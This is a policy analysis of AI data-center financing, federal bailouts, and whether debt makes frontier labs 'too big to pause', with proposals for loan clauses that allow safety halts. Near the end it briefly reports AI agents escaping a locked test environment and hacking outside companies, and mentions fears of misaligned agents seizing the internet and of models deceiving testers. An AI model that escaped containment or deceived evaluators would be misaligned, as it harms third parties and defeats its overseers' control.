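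On November 6, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, posted, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier labs and that "if one fails, others will take its place" (*Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*). OpenAI CEO Sam Altman then wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters". He suggested that governments could build and own computing reserves for their own use (CIOL's *Let the market decide*). The following day, unnamed officials said a backstop was not under consideration (Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)).

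Bloomberg reported on the October letter that same day, which drew attention to a gap in Altman's denial. He had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's data centers but not tax credits. Warren also objected that he had not rejected federal loans and guarantees for the AI industry as a whole.

### A guarantee and a tax credit on the same campus

A loan guarantee costs the government money only if the borrower defaults, while a tax credit costs it revenue at the start, whether or not the project succeeds. After granting a tax credit, the government normally owes nothing more if the borrower later defaults.

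The earlier SPV borrowed $2.0 billion against a $2.6 billion building and power connection. A federal guarantee might lower its interest rate from 7 percent to, say, 5.5 percent, because lenders would be relying on the US government. If Congress instead extended the chips tax credit, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) puts at 35 percent, to cover the project, the credit would be worth $910 million and the developer could borrow that much less.

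| | No support | Full guarantee | 35 percent tax credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.09 billion |
| Yearly loan payment | $189 million | $167 million | $103 million |
| DSCR with $240 million of rent | 1.27 | 1.43 | 2.33 |
| Cost to taxpayers at the start | Nothing | Nothing | $910 million |
| Debt left after five years | $1.72 billion | $1.68 billion | $0.94 billion |
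| Lenders' loss if the campus then sells for $1.2 billion | $520 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Taxpayers' further loss | Nothing | $480 million | Nothing |

The guarantee saves the borrower about $21 million a year, but it does not make the campus a safer investment. Lenders charged the extra 1.5 percentage points mostly because they might lose money, and taxpayers now bear that risk. The government could charge the borrower a fee for it, as private guarantors do, or cover only part of the loss. If it covered 80 percent, taxpayers would lose $384 million in this example and lenders $96 million, but lenders would want a somewhat higher rate than with a full guarantee.

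The credit protects lenders only if the developer uses it to borrow less. Lenders would be no safer if the developer still borrowed $2.0 billion and used the credit to replace its own $600 million. If the credit also covered the chips, it would be much larger, about $2.9 billion on the whole $8.2 billion campus.

### The moral hazard objection

Moral hazard is the temptation to take bigger risks when somebody else will bear the losses. Warren objected on these grounds in a letter to Sacks and the White House science director, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. She wrote that "we have seen this before", when a company takes on enough debt, makes enough risky bets, and then demands a bailout "so the economy does not crash". In her January letter to Altman, she called this "privatizing profits and socializing losses".

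A guarantee can make a bad project profitable for its owners. Suppose a data center costs $100 million, of which the owners put in $20 million and borrow the rest. It has an even chance of being worth $150 million or $30 million, so its average value is $90 million, less than it costs. (The example ignores ordinary interest.)

Without a guarantee, lenders to a project with an even chance of success would recover only $30 million if it failed, so they would demand $130 million if it succeeded. The owners would then receive either $20 million or nothing, an average of $10 million. That is less than the $20 million they would invest, so they would not build. With a free federal guarantee, lenders would accept $80 million. The owners would receive either $70 million or nothing, an average of $35 million, so they would build, and taxpayers would lose $25 million on average. A $25 million fee for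 the guarantee would deter the owners, but a government that wanted more data centers might be reluctant to charge it.

Warren calls tax credits and loan guarantees "important tools" for critical industries, and asks how taxpayers would share in the benefits. Her November letter overstated one of OpenAI's requests by describing the guarantees as a way to prop up the company's data center investments. Lehane had proposed them for manufacturers, although OpenAI would still have gained from cheaper equipment and shorter waits.

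Moral hazard can arise without a formal guarantee if lenders assume that the government will step in. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, thinks the comparison with banks is wrong because technology companies often fail. In autumn 2026, investors demanded yields of 15 percent on CoreWeave's debt, which suggests that lenders were not counting on a rescue, at least for the weaker borrowers.

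### Federal support and proposals since then

Some federal money supports data center construction through the power industry. In November 2025, the Department of Energy announced a $1 billion loan to help Constellation restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy. A pause at one lab would pose little risk to that loan as long as Microsoft kept paying for the power.

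Regulators have also made AI debt easier to sell. In August 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted certain data-center bonds from key securitization rules, according to *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026). This could help banks that are stuck with construction loans, but it moves the risk to other investors without reducing it.

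Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer mainly criticize the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 and sent to the House. They call it a "covert bailout", law professor Cheryl Block's term for help that comes through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition instead of cash. *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA* (Raskin, 2026) makes a similar charge.

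Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer acknowledge that the bill does not commit taxpayers to rescue AI companies, so "bailout" is a loose description of it. Faster permits would help lenders with unfinished sites but could hurt lenders with finished sites by easing the shortage of capacity.

Other members of Congress want to rule out a rescue in advance. On October 28, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled a resolution against federal bailouts of AI companies and of financial institutions made insolvent by their AI investments. Failing companies would go through bankruptcy instead (Luckey (2026), in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). The idea has some conservative support. Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, urges Republicans to embrace it. But the resolution is nonbinding, so even if the House adopted it,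 Congress could still vote for a bailout in a crisis.

President Trump has shown more interest in owning part of the labs. In June 2026 he said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the AI companies (Stan 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, and Anthropic would not take part (Tech Times 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*). By October, Trump would say only "I might" about taking stakes (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

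A government stake in the lab would help lenders only if the government paid for its shares. If the lab donated the shares, it would receive no cash, and a shareholder does not normally owe a company's debts.

Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, told CNBC in September that the leading AI companies "have to be nationalized" because their clients would otherwise sue them (Prior, 2026, *Palantir (NASDAQ)*). In June he had predicted that full nationalization would become the mainstream position of the left within two years (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*). He based his September argument on legal liability and did not mention the labs' debts. Palantir could also benefit from more government involvement in AI. Karp doubted that a lab like OpenAI would ever file to sell shares to the public, but Anthropic did so the following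 month.

If the government nationalized a lab, its suppliers would still need to know whether the Treasury backed their contracts. The government could promise to pay, or it could renegotiate from a very strong position.

The White House has also intervened at Nvidia, which guarantees some of CoreWeave's income. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, returned in November after an eleven-day absence, and its board cited "input from senior levels" of the government. The shares rose 31 percent in a day. *AI's First Bailout* (Vighi, 2026) treats this as a state rescue. The government did not guarantee anyone's debt, so the episode is weak evidence about whether lenders could expect a guarantee, though it suggests that the administration cares about AI companies' share prices.

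### The national security argument

OpenAI's case for federal support rests largely on competition with China. In his 2025 letter, Lehane points out that China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. He calls electricity "a strategic asset" and argues that public loans and guarantees would counter Chinese dominance in materials such as copper and rare earths.

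Lehane (2026) asked congressional leaders in May to secure "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, power and staff for running frontier models on government work. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. He argued that new models arrive every few months but computing capacity takes much longer to build, so the government must arrange capacity before it knows exactly what it will need. Otherwise, defenders could still be preparing for one jump in AI capabilities when the next arrives.

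This argument supports buying computing capacity more strongly than it supports guaranteeing a lab's loans. A purchase gives the government capacity it can use, while a guarantee may leave it with a failed borrower's debts and no right to the chips. OpenAI would profit from either, since it sells models to the government.

The government's purchases are still small compared with the labs' commitments. Lehane cites a *New York Times* report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, that would be enough to build and equip one 200-megawatt campus, with about $800 million left over.

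### What public support would do to a pause

A government could pay for a halt directly. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its sales and costs held steady after it stopped training, a public loan of about $22 billion would cover six months of losses. The government could release the money monthly, after auditors confirmed that training had stopped.

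The kinds of support under discussion would work less well:

| Support | Cash for the lab during a halt | What a halt could cost the government |
|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | None directly, but new loans are easier to get | Payments to lenders if the borrower defaults |
| Tax credit | Little, since it rewards construction | Nothing more on finished sites |
| Donated shares | None | A fall in the shares' value |
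| Shares bought for cash | One payment, which may have come years earlier | A fall in the shares' value |
| Computing purchases | Continuing fees, if existing models are good enough | Slower access to better models |

The right-hand column is the reason public support could make a pause harder. Suppose the government had guaranteed $100 billion of AI debt, and a halt raised the chance of default from 5 percent to 20 percent. If half the money were lost in a default, the expected cost to taxpayers would rise from $2.5 billion to $10 billion. (The probabilities are invented.)

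Owning shares could give the government an even larger interest in continued training. Altman has proposed giving it 5 percent of OpenAI, according to Prior. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth about $63 billion, and it would lose $31 billion if a halt cut the valuation in half. That loss would be small beside federal spending of roughly $7 trillion a year, but officials who had approved the investment might still be reluctant to order a halt that halved its value. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, Kyrylenko (2026) objects that public stakes would concentrate more power in Washington.

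The national security argument could also be used against a pause, because it implies that delay is dangerous. But Lehane's 2026 proposal is mainly about running models, which the government could keep doing while a lab stopped training new ones. The government could also rent the chips the lab had been using for training, which would bring the lab some income.

Safety conditions on government support could settle much of this in advance. The tax-credit and loan proposals in Lehane's 2025 letter do not provide for a pause. The Bloomberg commentary *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* argues that Congress should attach "clear and measurable public benefit requirements" to any support. Congress could count the ability to stop safely as one of those benefits, for example by requiring a lab to hold enough cash to cover a six-month halt.

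The administration has so far put responsibility for harm on the companies. In September 2026, during a public dispute over AI safety, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not act as a "liability shield" for the labs (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Prior reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had by then jointly urged the industry to slow down. Bessent's remark concerned liability for harm, so it does not rule out a loan to a paused lab, but a lab would be unwise to plan on one.

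The wording of any guarantee would matter as much as its size. If it excluded losses from a voluntary halt, lenders would have a strong reason to press the lab to keep training. Covering those losses in full would leave lenders little reason to object to a halt, but it would also give the lab less reason to save for one.

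## Judging the claim that labs are too big to pause

A lab would be too big to pause if a halt would cause such large losses for creditors and the economy that the lab, its backers or the government would prevent it. Proving this requires showing that the losses would be the reason the halt was prevented. A lab might accept large losses and stop anyway, or it might refuse to stop simply because it is afraid of losing to a rival. The most disputed kind of halt is one in which the lab stops all frontier training but keeps serving customers.

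Few people have made the full argument in print that labs are too big to pause. Most who come close ask whether labs are too big to *fail*. Slashdot's *Is OpenAI Becoming 'Too Big to Fail'?* relays a November 2025 article that warned of systemic risk if Sam Altman's plans for OpenAI failed. iTiger's *The Debt-Fueled AI Build-Out May Already be Too Big to Fail* reports that the fund manager James Pruskowski used the same phrase for the AI boom as a whole, which he compared to the building of the US highway system. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) comes closest. It describes enormous economic and geopolitical stakes standing in the way of a slowdown, but it does not argue that anyone would block a pause to protect creditors.

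Being too big to fail could make it easier for a lab to pause, because lenders would have little to fear from a training halt if the government were sure to pay a failing lab's bills. The claim that labs are too big to pause therefore needs a separate argument from the claim that they are too big to fail. It has three versions: that the lab could not survive a pause, that the financial system could not, and that governments would not permit one.

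### Whether the lab would survive

This version of the claim is strongest for a lab that halts alone, for a long time, while it is already losing money, as OpenAI is. The lab would still owe its computing bills, and its customers could move to newer models elsewhere. Anthropic's costs are similarly fixed while its sales are uncertain. The firm customer orders that Kahn reports for Anthropic equal about 1 percent of its committed spending.

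Many lab employees believe that stopping alone would be ruinous. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. According to Axios, the signatories say that no lab can slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure".

This argument is persuasive for a long halt at OpenAI. It is much less persuasive for Anthropic, which has been profitable and holds plenty of cash, and it hardly applies to Google or Meta. A halt of a few weeks would not bankrupt any of them.

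The petition also attributes the problem to competition rather than debt. A lab that owed nothing would still lose customers if it stopped improving its models. Debts and computing contracts mainly determine how long a lab could withstand that loss.

### Whether the financial system would survive

Schmedders makes the best argument for this version of the claim: if the technology giants cut their spending plans, lenders might refuse to refinance even sound projects. This could happen without a default.

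Shares are probably the larger danger. Axios puts about 40 percent of the stock market's value in companies tied to AI. Suppose those shares lost $12 trillion, the middle of the range in Hepp's severe scenario, and their owners spent 3 cents a year less for every dollar they lost. Spending would fall by $360 billion a year, or about 1 percent of US GDP. That is more than twice Hepp's highest estimate of lenders' losses. (The 3 cents is an assumption, and foreign shareholders would bear part of the fall.)

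Investors had a chance to react to a proposed slowdown in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the rate at which models improve, and Altman and other AI leaders quickly backed him. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, describes trading on the following Monday morning:

| Shares | Change |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Down almost 6% |
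| Nvidia | Down more than 3% |
| Amazon | Down about 1.6% |
| Meta | Up about 1.4% |
| Microsoft | Up 1.6% |
| Alphabet | Up almost 2% |

Neocloud shares also fell. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, the hyperscalers would "all stop building data centers and just digest what they have". Their spending would fall while revenue from finished sites kept coming in, as happened when Amazon cut back on new warehouses after the pandemic. If he is right, a slowdown would make it easier for the companies with the most AI debt to repay it, but it would hurt neoclouds, chipmakers and developers, which have less cash to absorb the loss.

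One morning's prices are weak evidence. Other conditions may have affected them, since oil had passed $108 a barrel, the ten-year Treasury yield had touched 5 percent, and investors expected another interest-rate rise. Luria doubted that the labs would slow down, because none had announced a moratorium on training. An actual halt could have produced a larger fall, and perhaps a different pattern.

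In November, a leadership crisis at Nvidia sent its shares down and the rest of the market with them (Tangermann, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*). Nam (2026), in *The AI boom had a really bad week*, reports major concerns about the financial system that week, but AI shares rallied before the month was over. The system withstood a severe scare about AI, but that scare didn't involve losing years of expected orders.

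The financial system would therefore probably survive a training halt at one lab. An industry-wide halt to new computing commitments could cause a recession, which would be serious but much less severe than a financial collapse.

### Whether governments would permit it

The Trump administration wants AI development to continue. On September 29, 2026, the president gathered the leaders of the main AI companies at the White House to announce a safety accord. Basu (2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord is voluntary, and Trump paired it with support for more data centers, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

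He also has a political reason to resist a halt. The policy writer Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, calls a stock market crash "political poison for any incumbent". The administration had a part in the return of Nvidia's chief executive, which shows it will intervene in a company's decisions when it considers the company important enough.

It is less clear how officials would stop a lab from pausing. An accord that lets labs police themselves also leaves them free to stop training. An administration could threaten to withdraw government contracts or permits, but it would have trouble forcing researchers to build a model they considered dangerous. Officials could much more easily decline to order a halt or refuse to help labs coordinate one. That could prevent an industry-wide halt, since Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

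Other politicians would accept the economic damage. Senator Bernie Sanders was told in a podcast interview that stopping all AI data centers would immediately cause a recession. He replied that the companies should have thought of that before investing so much in a technology that might be very dangerous, and added, "Reap what you sow". Tangermann reports that voters from both parties united against data centers in the November midterms. Stopping construction hurts lenders more than a training halt does, so a politician who would stop construction seems unlikely to block a training halt to protect lenders.

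Altman said in July that he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to pace development as models become more capable. Whether a government would permit a halt depends on who is in office and how frightened they are of the models. Debt is one consideration among several, and competition with China probably matters more.

### The comparison with banks

A bank can collapse within days because it lends for years and lets depositors withdraw at any time. If enough of them ask for their money at the same time, even a sound bank may have to sell its loans cheaply and fail. Banks also handle payments, so a large failure can leave other companies unable to pay their workers.

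| | Large bank | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Can creditors leave at once? | Yes, depositors can | Mostly not, but investors and lenders can refuse new money |
| What would customers lose in a failure? | Access to their deposits and payments | An AI service, which many could replace with a rival's |
| Who else would suffer? | Other banks and the companies that borrow from them | Cloud companies, chipmakers, builders and their lenders |
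| Is emergency help already in place? | Central bank loans and deposit insurance | No |

The biggest difference for a pause is that a lab can stop training without closing its service. Announcing a halt to new lending might cause a run on a bank, but a lab that announced a training halt would still be selling its existing models the next day, and its suppliers would still have to wait for their usual payment dates.

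The comparison works better for investment. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) puts peak investment in AI at 3.6 percent of US GDP, compared with 2.2 percent for the railroads and 1.1 percent for the internet and telecom boom. A few labs' plans support much of that spending. Axios (2025) quotes an analyst who warned that OpenAI's failure could slow the economy and reduce the value of the chips that secure billions of dollars in loans.

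Rescues of industrial companies may be a closer comparison. Leicht points out that the US government saved the carmakers in 2008–2009 because they employed many voters in an important state, and Lockheed in 1971 because the military needed it. He doubts OpenAI would get the same treatment, because it employs few people, other companies could reuse its data centers, and the public dislikes AI. He adds that a bust would weaken the case for a rescue, because people would ask why such an important technology had missed its revenue targets.

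A safety halt might change some of this. The lab would have stopped because its models were too capable to control, so nobody could say the technology had turned out to be unimportant. Voters might also be more willing to forgive help for a company that had stopped to protect them than for one that had made bad bets. But opponents of rescues are already organizing. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse them.

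Leicht also explains why a lab might exaggerate how much the economy depends on it. A reputation for being too big to fail would reassure investors and make it harder for politicians to withdraw support, even if no rescue ever came. A lab's claim that pausing its work would wreck the economy therefore deserves some suspicion.

Bank regulators impose stricter rules on banks whose failure would do more damage. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that AI companies' obligations should likewise grow with their importance, so that none becomes too big to fail.

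### Replies to the claim

Defenders of a pause can answer that creditors have several protections. A training halt does not cancel a computing contract, so a lab with enough cash can keep paying. If the lab runs out of cash, another customer may rent the capacity, though Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* warns of a glut of used chips if several labs stopped paying at once.

Shareholders also take losses before lenders do, but this protects some lenders far better than others. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a halt that halved the company's value would cost its shareholders $625 billion without causing any default. At the Stargate campus in Shackelford County, the owners' planned stake is so small that a modest fall in the site's value could expose the banks to losses.

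The most important reply is that a serious AI accident could cost creditors more than a halt. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Creditors as a group gain from a halt if:

reduction in the chance of an accident × creditors' loss in an accident > creditors' loss from the halt

Suppose a halt would cost them $5 billion and an accident $100 billion. They gain if the halt lowers the chance of an accident by more than 5 percentage points. (The amounts are invented.)

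An accident at one lab could also lead a government to order every lab to stop, and lenders to more careful labs could lose money as a result. Under a contract like OpenAI's with CoreWeave, an order that shut down the service could cancel the customer's fees, but the customer would still owe them if it halted voluntarily. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 accident at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, would do to the whole industry's reputation.

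This reply is weaker for an individual lender. A bank with a large loan to one developer might bear much of the cost of a halt but only a tiny share of the damage from an accident. The bank could then rationally prefer that the lab keep training, even if a halt would be better for creditors as a whole.

### How debt could discourage a pause without any default

Executives don't have to miss a payment to feel pressure from lenders. They only have to expect that a halt would make the next loan or share sale more expensive. Suppose an executive considers only the lab's own interests, and a training halt would certainly prevent an accident. The executive would stop training when the chance of an accident exceeds:

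cost of halting ÷ the lab's loss in an accident

| What the decision takes into account | Cost of halting | Loss in an accident | Halt if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales only | $20 billion | $400 billion | 5% |
| Lost sales and more expensive funding | $40 billion | $400 billion | 10% |
| The same, with the government expected to cover $100 billion of the lab's loss | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13% |
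| The harm to everyone | $40 billion | $2 trillion | 2% |

All the amounts are invented, but they show how lenders' expected reaction could double the risk a lab tolerates. The lab's loss is capped at $400 billion because the lab can't lose more than it is worth. Trout calls a company in this position "judgment-proof" and calls the effect of an expected bailout, as in the third row, "charity hazard".

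A lab that feared its lenders could avoid a pause without ever refusing one. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty companies each promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below them. A lab could choose a threshold that no model was likely to reach, or decide that weak safeguards were good enough. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty companies had not published the safety frameworks they promised. That suggests weak commitment, but three of the eight were Chinese, and there is no sign that debt was the reason.

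Amodei has acknowledged commercial pressure for some time. He told a magazine, in a profile that appears on Readwise, that "you can't really fight the market head-on." In a January 2026 essay, quoted in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he wrote that the race between companies would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", and that only legislation could solve this. Both statements are about competition and investors in general, and he doesn't mention lenders in either.

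Amodei's latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), gives more specific reasons for opposing a full stop. He calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that companies could build it safely. He doesn't mention creditors, but that is little evidence that they aren't an obstacle, since a chief executive whose company had just sold shares to the public would be unlikely to name them as one.

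The silence of Amodei's critics about debt is slightly more informative. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long alignment research will take and whether the world needs a deal with China. If debt were an obvious barrier to a pause, someone advocating one would have good reason to attack it.

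Anthropic's share filing provides evidence for and against the claim that labs are too big to pause. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology, so investors can't claim that a safety halt was unthinkable. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of its directors, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Lenders therefore can't vote to restart training, but they can still refuse to lend.

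### Halts that labs have accepted

OpenAI has already paused training at least once. In July 2026, it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios. Axios does not report how long the pause lasted or how much training it covered. The pause came before AI debt sales fell in the autumn and may have added to investors' worries, though they had many others.

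OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, when the company was losing billions of dollars a quarter. Anthropic delayed one model's pretraining to improve security. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead many times, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

These cases are good evidence that financial pressure does not prevent every costly safety decision, but weak evidence about a long halt. OpenAI had other models to sell when it shelved Astra, and it resumed training soon enough to release several new ones in September. No lab is known to have stopped frontier training long enough to strain its finances.

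The effect on executives may be the hardest to detect. If they set a threshold too high from the start, no model reaches it, and nobody has to discuss lenders' reactions in writing. The most useful evidence would be changes in a lab's thresholds around the time it raises money.

| Version | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A lab could not survive a training halt | A lab that halts alone misses its computing bills within months | A lab halts for six months, pays its bills and raises new money |
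| The financial system could not | After a halt, sound companies outside AI lose access to credit | Losses stay mostly with AI companies' shareholders and lenders |
| Governments would not permit it | Officials press a lab to resume training and cite markets or jobs | A government orders a halt, or tolerates one, while share prices fall |
| Debt makes executives less willing to pause | A lab loosens a safety threshold shortly before a large loan or share sale | Labs that need outside money halt as readily as labs that don't |

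## Loan terms that would allow for a pause

If executives hesitate to pause because they fear how lenders will react, they could negotiate terms for a pause before signing a loan. For example, a loan agreement could let the borrower postpone payments for six months if its customer halted AI development for safety reasons. No AI loan or computing contract is publicly known to contain such a term, though a confidential one might.

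The clause would matter mainly if the lab struggled to pay its computing fees, either because it had also stopped serving customers or because a long halt had used up its cash.

### Clauses that let countries postpone payments

Some small countries already borrow on similar terms. In 2004, a hurricane did damage worth more than twice Grenada's yearly output, and the country had to restructure its debt twice in about a decade. In the second restructuring, in 2015, it added a clause that lets it postpone bond payments after a severe storm. *Sovereign Debt Evolution* (Ho and Fontana, 2021) describes this clause and the ones Barbados adopted later. Ho and Fontana work at a law firm that advised Barbados, and they favor such clauses.

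Public lenders offer similar terms. The World Bank (2024) includes them in loans to small states, and UK Export Finance gives the wording it uses in *Climate Resilient Debt Clauses*.

| Debt | What triggers a deferral | Who decides | What the borrower can postpone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grenada's 2015 bond | A tropical cyclone with estimated losses above $15 million | A regional disaster insurer | One half-yearly payment, or two if losses reach $30 million, up to three times |
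| Barbados's later dollar bonds | An earthquake or flood with losses above $5 million, or a hurricane above $7.5 million | The same insurer, but bondholders can object | Two years of payments, up to three times |
| World Bank loans | Any natural disaster or health emergency | The borrowing government, by declaring a national emergency | Up to two years of payments |
| UK Export Finance loans | A disaster or epidemic that could make repayment harder | The lender | Payments due within 12 months, up to twice |

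A borrower that defers payments still owes the money. In the Caribbean bonds, unpaid interest is added to the principal and later installments rise. *Innovations in Sovereign Debt* (2023) points out that lenders can design a deferral that changes neither the present value of the payments nor the final repayment date.

These clauses have a short record of use. In August 2024, after Hurricane Beryl, Grenada became the first country to trigger one. It postponed just over $12.5 million of payments on a $112 million bond and about $5 million on other loans, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The World Bank's *Crisis Preparedness and Response Toolkit* (2024) reports that fourteen small states had signed up for the bank's version by November 2024 and one had used it. IFR's *Jamaica's debt lacks vital pause clause* (2025) reports that Jamaica's international bonds had no such clause when Hurricane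 Melissa struck in 2025.

The price of the clause is hard to isolate. The World Bank charges borrowers nothing for it, according to GlobalCapital's *World Bank to scrap parametric triggers for loan relief after climate disasters*. The Nature Conservancy's *Barbados Blue Bond for Ocean Conservation* describes a $146.5 million loan that lets Barbados postpone two years of principal. The loan costs 3.8 percent a year, or 4.9 percent with guarantee and other fees, but these rates are a poor guide to the price of the deferral option because a guarantor backs the loan. Private investors are willing to buy such debt. When Barbados sold $500 million of bonds with a pause clause in 2025, investors ordered more than it was offering, according to Song (2025).

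Corporate examples are less similar. Ho and Fontana mention that banks routinely sell capital instruments whose payments they can stop in times of trouble, but banks do this largely to satisfy their regulators. The G20 (2024) reports that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development planned to offer disaster clauses to cities as well as countries. A project loan with a clause for a voluntary safety halt would apparently be new.

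### Why a pause is harder to cover than a storm

A lab could abuse a contract that canceled its chip fees during a safety halt, because the lab itself decides when to stop training. Grenada, by contrast, cannot cause a hurricane to avoid a bond payment. Suppose a lab pays $100 million a month for chips and market rents fall until similar chips cost $70 million a month. The lab could declare a safety halt, rent the other chips and save $30 million a month.

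Postponing the fees instead of canceling them would remove that temptation, because the lab would eventually pay for both sets of chips. But a lab that was running out of money could still call its trouble a safety pause to gain six more months. Lenders would probably fear this most, because the chips they might have seized could lose value during those months.

The computing contract and the loan would also need matching clauses. Otherwise the lab could postpone its fees while the cloud company's subsidiary still owed its monthly loan payment, and the subsidiary could default even though the lab and the cloud company had both followed their contract. *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout*, a guide from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, warns that relief under one agreement does not automatically excuse obligations under another.

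An ordinary force majeure clause would be a poor substitute for a term that explicitly allows a pause. Quinn Emanuel cites a New York case in which the court refused to excuse a company that had "shut down its plant voluntarily" because environmental rules were costly. New York courts generally excuse a party only for events the clause names. A contract could name a government moratorium on training, but a lab would have to negotiate explicit protection for a voluntary halt.

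A hurricane seldom strikes every country a bank has lent to, but an industry-wide halt could stop several labs in the same month. A bank with ten AI loans might then lose income from all of them, so it would probably limit how many of its loans included the clause.

### Defining the trigger and choosing who certifies it

The World Bank at first used measured triggers. A hurricane had to sustain winds of 178 kilometers an hour for more than a minute, or an earthquake had to reach magnitude 7.0. Governments complained that floods and droughts did them more harm, and the Bank could not find a measure of either that was fair to every country. It now accepts a declaration of national emergency instead.

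A measured trigger for AI would face the same difficulty. A loan signed in 2026 might allow a deferral if a model passed a certain score on a hacking test, but the lab might want to pause in 2029 because a model had deceived its testers. Relying on the lab's own declaration would be more flexible, but lenders would trust it less, because a lab's board might face few consequences for declaring a false emergency, whereas a government would have to answer to voters.

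An outside body could certify that the lab had really stopped and that safety was the reason. The kind of computing audit that Dean and Larsen propose could help verify the stop, but the reason is harder to verify because a lab might have several motives. Lenders may not need to know the motive if the deferral is short, the unpaid money earns interest, and the lab can show that it has enough funding to resume payments afterwards. The funding requirement would exclude a lab that was simply failing.

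The certifier also needs a reason to be honest. Grenada can postpone payments only if the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF), the insurer that certifies the storm, also pays Grenada's insurance claim for it. CCRIF therefore has no reason to exaggerate the damage. An AI evaluator hired by a lab would have no money at stake and might want to please its client. The lab and its lenders could appoint the evaluator together and split its fee, or use a government testing body.

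The decision must also be quick. UK Export Finance allows itself up to 25 business days to acknowledge and answer a request, which would be too slow for a loan with monthly installments unless the borrower could skip one while waiting.

Lenders might ask for the right to veto a deferral. Barbados's later bonds let holders of half the debt block a deferral within 15 days, a right added to guard against abuse. Fitch said it would treat a deferral against the wishes of most investors as a default, according to Artemis' *Barbados embeds parametric nat cat clause in sovereign bond issue*. For an AI loan, an unrestricted veto could make the clause useless, because a lab could not count on a deferral when deciding whether to halt. A compromise could allow a veto only if the certifier had not confirmed the halt.

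### Deferring payments and holding a reserve

Suppose a cloud company's subsidiary borrows $3 billion to buy chips and repays it in equal monthly installments over five years, at an assumed interest rate of 8.5 percent. SOFR was 3.65 percent in February 2026, according to Trading Economics' *United States Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR)* (2026). Interest on CoreWeave's DDTL 5.0 loan is 4.5 points above SOFR, or 8.15 percent at the February rate. The assumed rate is slightly higher to allow for any increase in SOFR since then.

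monthly installment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻⁶⁰)

Here r is the monthly interest rate, 8.5 ÷ 12, or about 0.708 percent. The monthly installment is $61.5 million, so a six-month payment reserve would need to hold $369 million.

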